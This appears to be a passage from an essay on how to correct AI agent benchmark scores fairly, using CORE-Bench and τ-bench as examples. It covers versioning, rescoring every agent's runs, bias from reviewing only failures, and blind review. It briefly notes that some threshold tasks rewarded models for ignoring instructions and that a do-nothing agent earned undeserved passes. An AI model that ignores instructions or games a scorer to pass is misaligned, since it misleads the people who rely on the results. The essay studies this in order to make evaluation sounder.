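If a fault was only in the scorer, the tester can apply the corrected version to the saved runs. If the prompt, the harness or a limit has changed, the tester has to run the agents again, because the old runs no longer reliably show what the agents would do. CORE-Bench needed new runs to measure the effect of Claude Code, but its rounding fault only required rechecking existing answers. Closing a loophole in an airline policy also requires new runs, since the agent might have refused if it had read the clearer text.

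The correction has to cover every agent. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a manually corrected score for only one entry, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. That score, 95.5%, appears above Sonnet 4.5's 62.2% in the same harness, but the 62.2% comes from the old scoring. Unless someone also checks Sonnet 4.5's failures for rounded answers and unexpected methods, the fair comparison is between the old scores, 77.8% for Opus 4.5 and 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5.

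Each change to the rules needs a version number. An endgame with two bishops against a knight could be a draw or a win depending on which year's fifty-move rule applied, and a benchmark score can also depend on the version used. Princeton's leaderboard sensibly publishes separate results for two versions of τ-bench. *τ-bench (airline, original)* keeps all 50 tasks, with a warning that 24 have known faults, while *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves those 24 out. The best accuracy is 58.8% on the original set and 83.1% on the cleaned one. The average across the 13 agents listed rises from about 44% to 62%. Someone who compared a new agent's cleaned score with another agent's original score could easily mistake the effect of the cleanup for progress.

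A short note with each version can give readers what they need:

> In version 1.1, the scorer for task 17 accepts any answer within 0.01 of the key. In version 1.0, it rejected correct answers that agents had rounded to two decimal places. We rescored every saved run. Agent A's score rose from 60% to 61%, and Agent B's stayed at 58%.

### Whether correcting scores afterwards invites bias

A serious objection to correcting a test after seeing the results is that the people making the corrections know whom each one will help. A company can look hard for faults in the tasks its own model failed and leave the rest alone. Even an honest tester is more likely to question a surprising failure than a pass.

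The τ-bench review has some of this problem. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks that a model passes every time, and 40.0% over 25 tasks is equivalent to 10. The score nearly doubled because half the tasks had been removed, not because the models passed more of them. Removing tasks that were impossible to pass reliably would have this effect, but removing the 25 hardest tasks from a sound benchmark would have much the same effect, and Kirgis and colleagues had used low pass rates to choose which tasks to examine. Their case therefore depends on the specific faults they list, such as a passenger's name that doesn't match the database, rather than on the size of the rise.

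The language models were also told to stop reviewing a run as soon as they saw that it had passed, so the review could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. The do-nothing agent had shown that undeserved passes were common on these tasks.

Correcting only one agent's failures can distort a comparison. Suppose agents A and B each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but the scorer wrongly failed ten of each agent's runs and wrongly passed six. If A's developer reviews only A's failures, A's score rises to 70 while B's stays at 60. If someone reviews every run, both agents score 64.

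Leaving known errors in place also distorts scores. CORE-Bench's rounding fault penalised agents that gave sensible answers, and the threshold tasks rewarded models for ignoring instructions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't foresee every approach an agent will take, so reading logs will still be necessary even with better design. They are probably right, though running a reference solution would have caught the faults in their strongest examples.

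Testers should correct scores under a procedure they fixed in advance. The procedure should name the reviewers, who should not know which model they are judging or what the original result was, as with unexpected routes. They should review a random sample of passes as well as the disputed failures. When they find a fault, they should change the rule for the whole task, not just for the run that exposed it.

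Language models can do the first check for faulty tasks, but people should decide what to change. A manual review of τ-bench flagged 25 tasks as faulty. GPT-5 flagged 23 of those tasks and 12 others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of them and 9 others. In the procedure proposed for BIRD, a program similarly writes a report on each suspected error, and human annotators decide whether to revise the answer.

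People also disagree about which tasks to flag. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 of the airline tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25, including 20 of the same ones. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The cleaned benchmark has 25 or 26 tasks, depending on which list a tester uses, or 21 if either team's flag is enough to remove a task. The published results should list the nine disputed tasks under their own heading and give scores with and without them. If leaving those tasks out reverses the ranking of two agents, the benchmark hasn't shown which is better.
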